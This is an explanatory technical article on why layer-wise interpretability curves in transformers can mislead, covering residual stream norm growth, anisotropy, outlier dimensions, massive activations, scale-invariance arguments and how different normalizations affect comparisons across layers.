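# Residual stream norm growth and other confounds in comparing representations across layers

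## The residual stream and what a layer-wise curve compares

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. In language models, researchers usually study the transformer, a network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on every position separately. To find where in the stack something happens, researchers often plot a layer-wise curve, which shows a quantity measured at every layer against layer number.

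Researchers tend to draw conclusions from the shape of such curves. A peak two-thirds of the way through the layers suggests that the model determines the result there, and a flat stretch at the end suggests that the last layers do little. This reasoning assumes that a unit of the measured quantity means the same thing at layer 5 and at layer 50, which may not be true for several reasons related to how a transformer builds its activations.

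### How a transformer builds the stream

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, and every attention and MLP block adds its output to that vector. The running vector is the residual stream, and the vector that a block adds is its write. In most major language models, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a block reads a normalized copy of the stream, while its write goes onto the unnormalized original:

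h(l+1) = h(l) + F(norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the stream before block l, F is the block, and norm( ) is a normalization function. Transformers with this arrangement are called pre-norm. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each output stays in the sum at full size unless a later block cancels it.

Two normalization functions are common. LayerNorm, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write it, takes a vector v with d coordinates, subtracts the mean of those coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

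LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ) / σ + β, where μ = (1/d) Σ vₖ and σ² = (1/d) Σ (vₖ − μ)²

Training sets the gain γ and the bias β, one number each per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that leaves out the mean:

RMSNorm(v) = g · v / RMS(v), where RMS(v) = √((1/d) Σ vₖ²)

With gains of one and no bias, LayerNorm turns v = (3, 1, −1, 1) into roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Both results have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. The vector (30, 10, −10, 10) gives the same two results, because RMS(αv) = α · RMS(v) for any positive α and the factor cancels. Rescaling the stream therefore doesn't change the input to a pre-norm block, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

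LayerNorm subtracts the average over the coordinates of each token's vector, not the average over tokens, so a vector that all tokens share mostly remains.

The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 model for filling in masked words, are post-norm, meaning they normalize after the addition instead. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared both arrangements with a third that also normalizes each write, as Google's Gemma 2 does. They trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and tracked how the stream's variance changes with depth.

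| Placement | Update | Variance of the stream with depth, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h(l+1) = norm(h(l) + F(h(l))) | Roughly constant |
| Pre-norm | h(l+1) = h(l) + F(norm(h(l))) | Grows exponentially |
| Peri-norm | h(l+1) = h(l) + norm(F(norm(h(l)))) | Grows roughly linearly |

Some current models no longer keep a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes hyper-connections, which keep several parallel copies of the stream, mix them at every block with a learned matrix, and give the block a weighted combination. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) concerns a design that replaces the fixed sum with learned attention over the outputs of earlier blocks. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. With several copies, even "the length of the stream at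 layer 20" is ambiguous until the researcher picks a copy or a combination.

### A probing curve, a lens curve and a steering curve

Two measurements recur in this literature. The norm of an activation vector is its Euclidean length, ‖h‖ = √(Σ hₖ²), and is distinct from the normalization function norm( ) in the update above. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), ignores length and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

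Probing curves come from fitting a small model separately to each layer's activations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, did this for grammar. They took the residual stream of BERT and four other models at successive checkpoints (26 for BERT) and fitted a linear map into 64 dimensions at each one. The fit makes the squared distance between two mapped words approximate the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. The curve shows the share of tree edges that the map recovers at each checkpoint. Each point comes from a different map, so the curve reflects how well each fit went as well as what each layer holds.

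A lens turns an intermediate layer's activation into scores over the vocabulary, as though the network had stopped at that layer. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own final normalization and output matrix. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied it at every layer of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They plotted how far the lens's distribution was from the model's final distribution and how many of their top five tokens matched. In both plots, the lens's output starts to move sharply toward the model's final output around the middle of the network.

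Lens curves can depend heavily on how the researcher scores them. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the activation by an averaged linear approximation of the remaining layers. He tracked how highly the lens ranked a concept, such as the language of a passage, in the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. A task that required the concept had its largest effect at layer 26 when Mazaheri scored rank as a percentile of the vocabulary, and at layer 41 when he used a logarithmic scale. The vocabulary has 248,320 entries, so the percentile scores for ranks 1 and 25 differ by only 0.0001, which flattens the curve where the concept is most visible.

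To make a steering curve, a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, giving h(l) + v, and lets the network run on. The researcher repeats this at each layer and plots the change in behavior. As Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, every later block reads the altered stream through nonlinear functions and so writes something different, which means the vector does not simply pass through to the output unchanged. A related method replaces the stream with an activation from another prompt. When Mazaheri did this layer by layer, the replacement had no detectable effect of the expected kind on the model's answers up to layer 33, and a clear one from layer 36. The researcher chooses the length of a steering vector, whereas a replacement taken from the same layer of another run already has roughly the normal length for that layer.

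### What else changes with depth

The residual stream's norm tends to grow because each layer adds to the stream. Adding a write w to the stream h makes its squared norm ‖h‖² + 2h·w + ‖w‖², which is larger than before unless w points against h strongly enough. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes norm growth to this addition, since even writes at right angles to the stream lengthen it. The amount of growth varies by model. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, the norm rises 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. Distances between tokens, variances and other scale-dependent quantities can rise with the norm even if the arrangement of the tokens stays the same.

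Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but it is affected by anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if directions were uniform. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. A common offset is enough to produce this. If every token's vector is a shared part m plus an individual part x that averages to zero, the mean cosine is roughly ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + mean ‖x‖²), whatever the individual parts encode. Conversely, *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the mean makes the average cosine indicate perfect uniformity, however unevenly the points are distributed. In the six models studied in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines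 their Variance* (2024), the shared part's fraction of the mean squared norm generally grows with depth, so a similarity curve can rise without any change in how words relate to one another.

Sometimes a handful of coordinates supply most of the offset. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance is far larger than that of the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call it a rogue dimension. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, they found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the rest averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so one large term can dominate it. If 767 coordinates take random values of +1 or −1 and one more equals 100 in every token, any two tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. Deleting that coordinate lowers it to about 0.

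Massive activations are rarer and more extreme than outlier dimensions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a single value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations appeared in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An outlier dimension, by contrast, is typically large across many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between the coordinates with massive activations and those that met an older definition of outlier features.

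Massive activations can distort layer-wise curves because they are present at some layers and not others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write them, they persist through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them with writes of opposite sign. An average over tokens can show this rise, plateau and fall because of position 0 alone. If 99 tokens have a norm of 25 and the token at position 0 has a norm of 3,000, the mean norm is about 55, although no token has a norm near 55. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, excluded the beginning-of-sequence token from their averaged plots because its norm followed a different pattern.

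Using the same fixed number at every layer can also distort a comparison, because its effect can depend on the length of the activations. Researchers often train a linear probe with a penalty λ‖w‖² on its weights w to prevent overfitting. If activations are four times longer, weights a quarter of the size give the same predictions with one-sixteenth of the penalty, so the same λ restrains the probe less. A steering vector of constant length becomes a smaller fraction of the stream as the stream grows. The older definition of outlier features, from Dettmers and colleagues, counts a coordinate if it exceeds 6.0 in enough layers and tokens, so a coordinate that merely keeps its share of a growing stream will eventually exceed the threshold.

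### The question to put to a curve

For any layer-wise finding, it therefore makes sense to ask whether the curve would change if only the scale of the stream changed, or only the offset common to all tokens, or only a few dominant coordinates or tokens.

For scale there is an exact argument. Mazaheri points out that for any choice of positive constants a(l), one per layer, some network computes the same function as the original but has the stream a(l)h(l). To see why, write g(l) for the rescaled stream. Normalization cancels the constant, so each block reads what it read before, and the update becomes:

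g(l+1) = (a(l+1) / a(l)) · g(l) + a(l+1) · F(norm(g(l)))

The new network differs from the original only by a fixed multiplier on the stream and another on each write. The final normalization cancels the last constant, and every prediction stays the same. But the norm curve can take any shape, depending on the constants. A curve that changes under this rescaling cannot by itself support a claim about what the network computes. Mazaheri excluded one class of measurements for this reason and took the rest after the model's final normalization.

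Norm growth in the trained network could still serve a purpose. Heimersheim and Turner suspect that it does, since cancelling an old write is hard for a block that receives only the normalized stream, while overshadowing it with a slightly larger new write is easy. Their explanation depends on the size of a write relative to the stream it is added to. Both multipliers in the rescaled update contain a(l+1), so this ratio is the same in the two networks, and the hypothesis can be tested with a quantity that passes the scale test.

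This equivalence does not extend to offsets and dominating values, because the network may depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, and mean accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular input. Timkey and van Schijndel studied outlier dimensions by zeroing coordinates one at a time, and found that those dominating cosine similarity were not the ones with the most influence on the model's predictions. A curve that depends on a few such values may still reflect a real feature of the network, but it is poor evidence for a claim about word meaning or grammar until the researcher shows that the rest of the vector behaves the same way.

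## Norm growth from GPT-2 XL to current models

Heimersheim and Turner measured how fast the residual stream's norm grows in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They had GPT-4 write dozens of texts resembling GPT-2's training data, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm at every layer and token position except position 0. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a roughly 4.9-fold increase over 36 layers (1.045³⁶).

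Heimersheim and Turner made the same plot for a range of other open models, and most had long stretches of exponential growth. In two very small ones, distilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, the growth sped up with depth. The norm fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner because they expected old content to be difficult to remove in a pre-norm transformer.

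### How large the writes have to be

How much a write w lengthens the stream h depends on the relative write size, r = ‖w‖ / ‖h‖, and on the cosine similarity c of w and h. Dividing the squared norm after the write, ‖h‖² + 2h·w + ‖w‖², by ‖h‖² and taking the square root gives the growth factor:

g = √(1 + r² + 2rc)

If r and c are constant across layers, so is g, and the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially. The norm of the writes then grows at the same rate.

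By contrast, if the token's starting vector and every write have length s and are all at right angles to one another, each write adds s² to the squared norm. The norm then grows as a square root, reaching s√(n + 1) after n writes. With one such write per layer, it would rise only about 2.6-fold between layers 5 and 41.

In an untrained pre-norm transformer, all blocks receive normalized inputs, so the vectors they add to the residual stream have the same expected length, as Csordás and colleagues point out. Kim and colleagues found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at initialization, the stream's variance rose roughly linearly with depth, which means its norm grew roughly as the square root of depth. Exponential growth appeared during training.

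The write's direction also determines how far it turns the stream. A write at right angles forms the short side of a right triangle with h, so the angle θ between the old and the new stream satisfies:

tan θ = ‖w‖ / ‖h‖

For other directions, the formula is tan θ = r√(1 − c²) / (1 + rc). The table applies both formulas to growth of 4.5% per layer.

| Cosine similarity of write and stream | Relative write size needed | Angle by which the stream turns |
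|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 42% | 24° |
| 0 | 30% | 17° |
| 0.1 | 22% | 12° |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4° |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0° |

The same norm curve could therefore come from a network that turns its residual stream by 17° at every layer or from one that only lengthens it. Equal-sized writes at right angles to the stream turn it less each time, by about 18° at the tenth write and about 6° at the hundredth.

Heimersheim and Turner predicted far too little norm growth in GPT-2 XL when they treated the attention and MLP writes as uncorrelated with the stream, and far too much when they treated them as perfectly aligned with it. This implies that the writes point partly along the stream on average, although Heimersheim and Turner did not measure the cosine directly.

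### Which parameters produce the growth

Normalization gives every block an input of about the same length, so something other than input length must make later blocks write longer vectors. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights or normalization gains. Or normalization might preserve a property of the stream, such as the number of features it contains, and blocks might write longer vectors when there are more features. To distinguish these explanations, they looked for growth that does not depend on the contents of the stream.

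For attention, Heimersheim and Turner examined the matrices through which each of a layer's 25 heads copies information. The size of these matrices grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the real attention writes, which supports the first explanation. However, the matrices turned random inputs into outputs about five times longer than the real writes. The researchers' software also merges each normalization gain with the matrix that follows it, so the increase may come partly or wholly from the gains.

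For the MLP blocks, they used random input vectors normalized to the same mean and variance at every layer. Between layers 30 and 43, the norms of the resulting outputs grew at the same rate as those of the real MLP outputs. Surprisingly, none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at that rate. The share of neurons with a positive input to their activation function did grow from layer 5 to about layer 20. It grew for random vectors too, so the trend comes from each layer's parameters. Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did, which helps explain why their outputs had larger norms than the real ones.

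Together, these tests suggest that the growth is built into the parameters. The evidence is still incomplete, because the MLP outputs matched over only 14 layers, and Heimersheim and Turner said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

### Norm profiles of recent models

The residual stream norm often grows faster in recent models than in GPT-2 XL, and at a less regular rate. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, and reported growth of one to two orders of magnitude across depth. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, *Intrinsic Structure* gives a growth factor of 1.326 per layer, compared with 1.111 for GPT-2 small and 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B. The Qwen figure can only be a local rate, because growth at that rate across all 36 layers would multiply the norm more than 10,000-fold.

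*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the residual stream norm rises slowly through the early and middle layers, then sharply in roughly the last quarter. It interprets the late rise as part of a distinct reasoning stage, because features related to reasoning become more active at the same depth. The norm curve adds little support for this interpretation, since rescaling the residual stream by a different factor at each layer can give the curve any shape without changing the model's predictions.

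In a 46-layer Gemma model, by contrast, the norm's percentage growth per layer slows with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a mean norm of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. The norm therefore grows by about 11% per layer up to layer 12, 10% from there to layer 31 and 6% over the last 14 layers, where it still more than doubles.

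Absolute norms also differ between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared GPT-J, Pythia and Llama at five layers each, stopping before the final layers. Over those layers, the norm grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama. But at all five layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama, so a norm of 50 could be large in one model and small in another.

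Within a single layer, by contrast, norms can be very similar. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and found a standard deviation of only 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean, averaged over layers. The spread tended to be smaller in wider models, roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the width, as expected for vectors with many independent coordinates. Guda used only 40 prompts per model, all from the prompt set with the least variety in meaning, so ordinary text may well produce a wider spread.

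Gupta and Shenk gave models prompts about time spans from one day to 500 years and averaged the activations for each span. The raw distance between these averages increased with depth, which norm growth alone could produce. A second set of measurements, also in raw units, compared the shapes of the short-span and long-span point clouds. For prompts that named the time span, one of these measurements peaked in the first third of every model and then fell by 37% to 79% toward the output. Norm growth would make it rise with depth, so norm growth cannot explain the fall.

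### Why training might favor a growing norm

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that old writes are harder to cancel than to outweigh. For example, suppose an early block wrote a vector v and a later block has to remove it. The later block must write −v at full size, but its input does not include the stream's norm. If its weights are set for a norm 10% above the true one, it writes −1.1v and leaves −0.1v behind. Outweighing v does not require this precision. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer, a vector that later blocks leave alone shrinks to about a fifth of its original share of the stream between layers 5 and 41.

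*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument. After L independent writes of length 1, the stream is about √L long, so a block needs a write of about that length to overwrite it. If every write were as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the norm would grow by a factor of √2, or 41%, at each step. GPT-2 XL's norm grows far more slowly, which suggests that the layers gradually dilute old content rather than each overwriting it completely.

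Guda's measurements weaken the premise that cancellation is hard. If norms at a layer vary by only 2% to 4%, weights adjusted to the average norm could remove nearly all of an unwanted vector. Heimersheim and Turner themselves suggested that some models learn to predict the scale, which would explain the falling norms in EleutherAI's models. Consistent with this, the norm at position 0, where the activation is highly predictable, falls again in late layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that a block can still match the norm only on average, so its write will be too large or too small for a token with an unusual norm. How much this matters depends on how widely norms vary in ordinary text, and Guda's set of prompts is too narrow to establish that.

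Weight decay is a common training penalty that pulls weights toward zero, and longer writes from normalized inputs require larger weights somewhere. Norm growth despite a penalty on all weights would be separate evidence that the growth is useful, because it presumably improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Heimersheim and Turner noted similar growth in models trained with weight decay, but they later added that many training setups exempt the normalization gains, which can then lengthen the writes without being penalized. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* considers the gains the likely source of the large writes, and in that case growth under weight decay is weak evidence that the growth is useful.

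### Architectures that limit growth

In 2025 Wenfang Sun and colleagues introduced the term "curse of depth" for the tendency of deep layers in pre-norm models to contribute little, which they traced to the growing variance of the residual stream. Normalization divides a small change in the stream by the stream's current scale before a block receives it. If the stream grows and the block's weights do not, the block responds less to such changes, and the layer passes its input through almost unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tested this with pre-norm models whose configurations differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models ended with a higher variance, and their layers scored lower on measures of usefulness.

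Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalization in layer l by a fixed factor:

LN_l(h) = (1/√l) · LayerNorm(h)

*IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, adopts it so that deeper layers have a proportional effect on the output.

A simple calculation suggests that LayerNorm Scaling alone does not achieve this. The calculation assumes that the starting vector has length 1, the writes are at right angles to the stream, and each write's length is proportional to the length of the block's input. Without scaling, every write has length 1, and the 32nd joins a stream of length √32 ≈ 5.7, so its relative size is about 18%. With scaling, the stream is shorter, at √(1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31) ≈ 2.2, but the 32nd write shrinks by a larger factor, to 1/√32 ≈ 0.18, so its relative size falls to about 8%.

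*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three tests of how much models use their later layers and found no discernible benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. It concluded that the method concentrates computation in earlier layers. Training can also counteract the method's fixed scaling factors. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined a 24-layer model with LayerNorm Scaling, in which the factor falls from 1 in the first layer to about 0.2 in the last. The learned gains rose enough that the combined multiplier at the attention inputs never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value.

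Other designs, such as peri-norm, control the writes directly. If each write has a roughly constant variance β₀ and is uncorrelated with the stream, then Var(h(l+1)) ≈ Var(h(l)) + β₀, which accounts for the roughly linear growth in peri-norm models. In Kim and colleagues' largest comparison, using 3.2-billion-parameter models, peri-norm averaged 58.6% on five benchmarks and pre-norm 56.7%. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large model, trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, that uses a similar arrangement. Its output gains are initialized to smaller values in deeper networks to keep training stable.

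The norm can still grow quickly when writes are normalized, because the output normalization has a learned gain. The 46-layer Gemma model appears to be the largest version of Gemma 2, which uses peri-norm. If its variance had grown linearly between the first and last layers, the norm at layer 12 would have been about 22,000, but the measured value was 3,300. A likely reason is that later writes are longer despite being normalized, as Srivastava and Kanan found in Gemma 2 9B, where the gains on the MLP outputs increase almost steadily with depth.

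*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* makes the size of each write proportional to the current norm of the stream. The first version was unstable because writes tend to point along the stream early in training, which made the norm grow multiplicatively across layers. The final version removes the part of each write that is parallel to the stream, so the write mainly changes the stream's direction. A learned limit and an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1 determine the relative write size and, through the tangent formula, the angle. The resulting models reached a lower training loss than standard transformers, especially when they were deep. The standard models' norms were up to 120 times larger.

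### Whether growth is a defect

Srivastava and Kanan argue that researchers have been wrong to treat norm growth as a problem. They examined the normalization gains of 16 trained models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLP blocks increase almost steadily with depth, and the vector of gains also changes direction gradually. About 99% of the coordinates follow the same trajectory. They interpret this pattern as a code for depth, similar to the position codes that mark each token's place in a transformer's input, and see norm growth as a reflection of it.

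The pattern has exceptions. The gains before the attention blocks show no clear trend in the pre-norm models, and neither do the MLP gains in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. The word "code" may also be too strong. Each layer has its own weights and a fixed depth, so it needs no signal to identify its position. Gains would also rise with depth if they only compensated for a growing stream, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* proposes.

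The stronger evidence comes from LayerRoPE, an architecture that Srivastava and Kanan built on this idea. It replaces the separate gains of each layer with one shared set, scaled and rotated according to the layer number. The scaling factor is a constant times (l + 1)^β, where l is the layer number, counted from zero, and β is learned separately for the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, training scaled down the inputs to later blocks and scaled up their outputs. The output multiplier grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. The final variance of the residual stream was 4 times that of an ordinary pre-norm model and 14 times that of a model with LayerNorm Scaling.

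The LayerRoPE models performed better despite their larger residual stream norms. At 6.7 billion parameters, with the same learning rate for every method, validation loss was 2.377 for LayerRoPE, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling, 2.514 for peri-norm and 2.545 for pre-norm. Srivastava and Kanan also trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. Peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth and kept improving over almost the whole range. A model with a large norm can therefore still use its depth effectively, and suppressing norm growth does not guarantee that it will.

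The norm-agnostic design and LayerRoPE both let a late block write in proportion to the residual stream, although they seem to support opposite conclusions about norm growth. The norm-agnostic design scales each write to the current norm, while LayerRoPE learns longer writes for later layers. Both control the size of writes relative to the stream, which depth-dependent rescaling leaves unchanged. Norm growth is harmful in this respect only if writes don't grow in proportion to the stream. Ordinary pre-norm models have no mechanism to ensure that they do, and in Llama 3.1 70B the writes become smaller relative to the stream in the second half of the network.

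Growth can still affect how a model learns, because two networks that compute the same function with different norms have different weights, and so can receive different weight-decay penalties and gradients. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that growth is a defect partly because weight decay discourages later layers from developing the large weights that a large-norm stream requires. Srivastava and Kanan trained the language models in their main comparison without weight decay, so their results do not show whether growth is equally harmless with it.

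## Normalization choices and what each one removes

By Mazaheri's rescaling argument, a norm curve can take any shape while the network's predictions stay the same. The details of his construction show which other measurements depend on the scale of the stream. Mazaheri starts from a pre-norm network, picks a positive constant a(l) for each layer, and makes three changes:

1. He multiplies the token embeddings by a(0), so the stream starts as a(0)h(0).
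2. He multiplies the output matrices of each block l by a(l).
3. After each block, he multiplies the sum of stream and write by a(l+1) / a(l).

The stream and the write are then both scaled by a(l) at each addition, so their sum is a(l)h(l+1), which step 3 turns into a(l+1)h(l+1). The logits, the vocabulary scores that the model converts into probabilities, stay the same.

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B, with a constant of 1 below layer 20 and 2 from layer 20 onward. No logit changed by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error at 32-bit precision. He also tracked the Jacobian from each layer to the last one, the matrix that gives how much a small change in each coordinate at that layer changes each final coordinate. The rescaling should multiply this matrix by a(L) / a(l), which is 2 at layer 19 and 1 at layer 20, and its mean diagonal entry changed by exactly those factors. A plot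 of the mean diagonal entry by layer would therefore gain a twofold step between layers 19 and 20, although the model's predictions are the same.

The constants have to differ between layers, because a factor common to all of them leaves the Jacobian unchanged. At 16-bit precision, the results of the same test drifted by about 3%, enough to obscure an exact identity.

### Which quantities allow a comparison between layers

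The same algebra gives the factor by which rescaling multiplies other common measurements.

| Quantity at layer l | Factor |
|---|---|
| Norm of the stream, distance between two tokens | a(l) |
| Variance, squared distance | a(l)² |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the stream | 1 / a(l) |
| Jacobian from layer l to the last layer | a(L) / a(l) |
| Gradient multiplied by activation | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of two tokens | 1 |
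| Ratio of two tokens' norms | 1 |
| Share of the variance along one direction | 1 |
| Relative write size, angle by which a write turns the stream | 1 |

Only a quantity with a factor of 1 can be compared across layers on its own. A shared offset or a dominant coordinate can still distort that comparison, as both do with cosine similarity.

Relative write size has a factor of 1 only if the researcher divides by the stream that actually enters the addition. A common shortcut is to store the stream at every layer and subtract successive layers to obtain the writes. In the rescaled network, where g(l) = a(l)h(l), the subtraction gives:

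g(l+1) − g(l) = a(l+1)F(norm(h(l))) + (a(l+1) − a(l))h(l)

The last term does not come from the block. Suppose a write is 10% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, and the constant doubles at that layer. The difference is then h + 2F, which is 102% as long as the earlier stream, so the write looks about ten times larger than it is.

In an ordinary pre-norm transformer all the constants are 1 and subtraction recovers the write exactly. In a post-norm model such as BERT it does not, because normalization after the addition changes the old stream as well. Some pre-norm models also have a multiplier on the stream. *u-μP* (2024), a training scheme designed to keep activations near a standard deviation of 1, replaces the plain sum with:

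h(l+1) = (h(l) + τ · write) / √(1 + τ²)

If the stream and the write are equally long and at right angles, the norm stays constant. With τ = 0.3, a plain sum would instead make the stream 4.4% longer at every block, so its norm would grow exponentially, even though each block turns the stream by 17° in both cases.

### Why the norm still matters within one model

Mazaheri notes that his rescaled network computes the same function but has a different architecture. A standard transformer has no multiplier on its skip connection, the path that carries the stream around each block, and changing the transformer's weights cannot generally replace that multiplier. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that rescaling the matrices that produce the stream affects the skip connection and the block's normalized input differently. Rescaling a block's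 own matrices changes its write relative to the stream.

Within one trained model, the norm affects how far a block's write turns the stream. A write at right angles to the stream and 30% as long turns it by 17°. If we double the stream just before that block and change nothing else, the block writes the same vector, but the stream turns by only 8.5°. At position 0, where the norm may be 100 times that of other tokens, a write of ordinary length turns the stream by less than 0.2°.

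This allows two kinds of claim about norms. A researcher can compare tokens at the same layer, since a(l) cancels from the ratio of their norms. They can also compare the stream's norm with the length of the writes to judge whether late blocks change the stream's direction much. The norm curve alone is not enough to judge this.

### Whether angles and coordinates are arbitrary too

A broader version of the argument would also rule out cosine similarity. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) considered a hidden layer h followed by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because D⁻¹ and D cancel. But D can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the angles between vectors and therefore their cosine similarity.

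Cain applied such a change to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbors before and after the change. The average overlap (shared neighbors divided by all neighbors on either list) was 0.72, which corresponds to keeping about eight of the ten. In a convolutional network for photographs, the similarities changed by only 0.05, but the overlap was about the same.

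The argument applies less directly to the residual stream. A pre-norm block divides the stream by its length before any weight matrix multiplies it, and D generally changes the lengths of different tokens' vectors by different factors. A rotation preserves all lengths, and according to *ARO* (2026), a pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after a rotation of the stream, provided the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix all use the same rotation. Rotation and depth-dependent rescaling both leave cosine similarity unchanged.

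Someone who accepts any network with the same predictions as equivalent, even one with a different normalization function, would still have to give up cosine similarity. Mazaheri's network departs from the standard architecture, but it needs only one extra number per layer, whereas Cain's change would require a new normalization function. This difference seems a good reason to treat the stream's overall scale as arbitrary and its angles as mostly meaningful.

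Standardization and ranks work coordinate by coordinate, so rotating the stream can change their results. The learned gain in a normalization layer also multiplies each coordinate separately, so the trained network depends on its particular axes. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) allows only reordering coordinates and flipping their signs in RMSNorm models, and only reordering and a single sign flip shared by all coordinates in LayerNorm models. None of these operations changes cosine similarity after standardization. Rotating the stream without changing the model's output is possible only if the gains are first merged into the matrices that follow them.

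### What each normalization does

The table compares the main normalization choices. Most address only one or two of the confounds, and any of them can remove real differences between layers.

| Choice | Removes | Leaves | May destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Scale, offset, dominant coordinates and tokens | Nothing |
| One constant per layer | Overall scale of the layer | Offset, dominant coordinates, long tokens | Relative write size, if the writes do not get the same constant |
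| Each token's own norm | All differences in length | Offset, dominant coordinates | How far a given write turns each token |
| Model's normalizer with learned gain | Length, and the influence of coordinates with small gains | Most of the offset | Comparability, if each layer uses its own gain |
| Mean subtraction | Offset | Scale, high-variance coordinates | Whatever all sampled tokens have in common |
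| Standardization | Offset, differences in variance between coordinates | Correlations between coordinates | Meaningful differences in variance |
| Removal of top principal components | Offset, directions with the most variance | Scale of the other directions | Any signal in the removed directions |
| Whitening | Scale, all differences in variance, all correlations, and the offset if the data are centered | Structure that variances and correlations do not capture | Which directions vary most |
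| Ranks | Scale, size of extreme values | Outliers at the top or bottom rank | Sizes of all differences |

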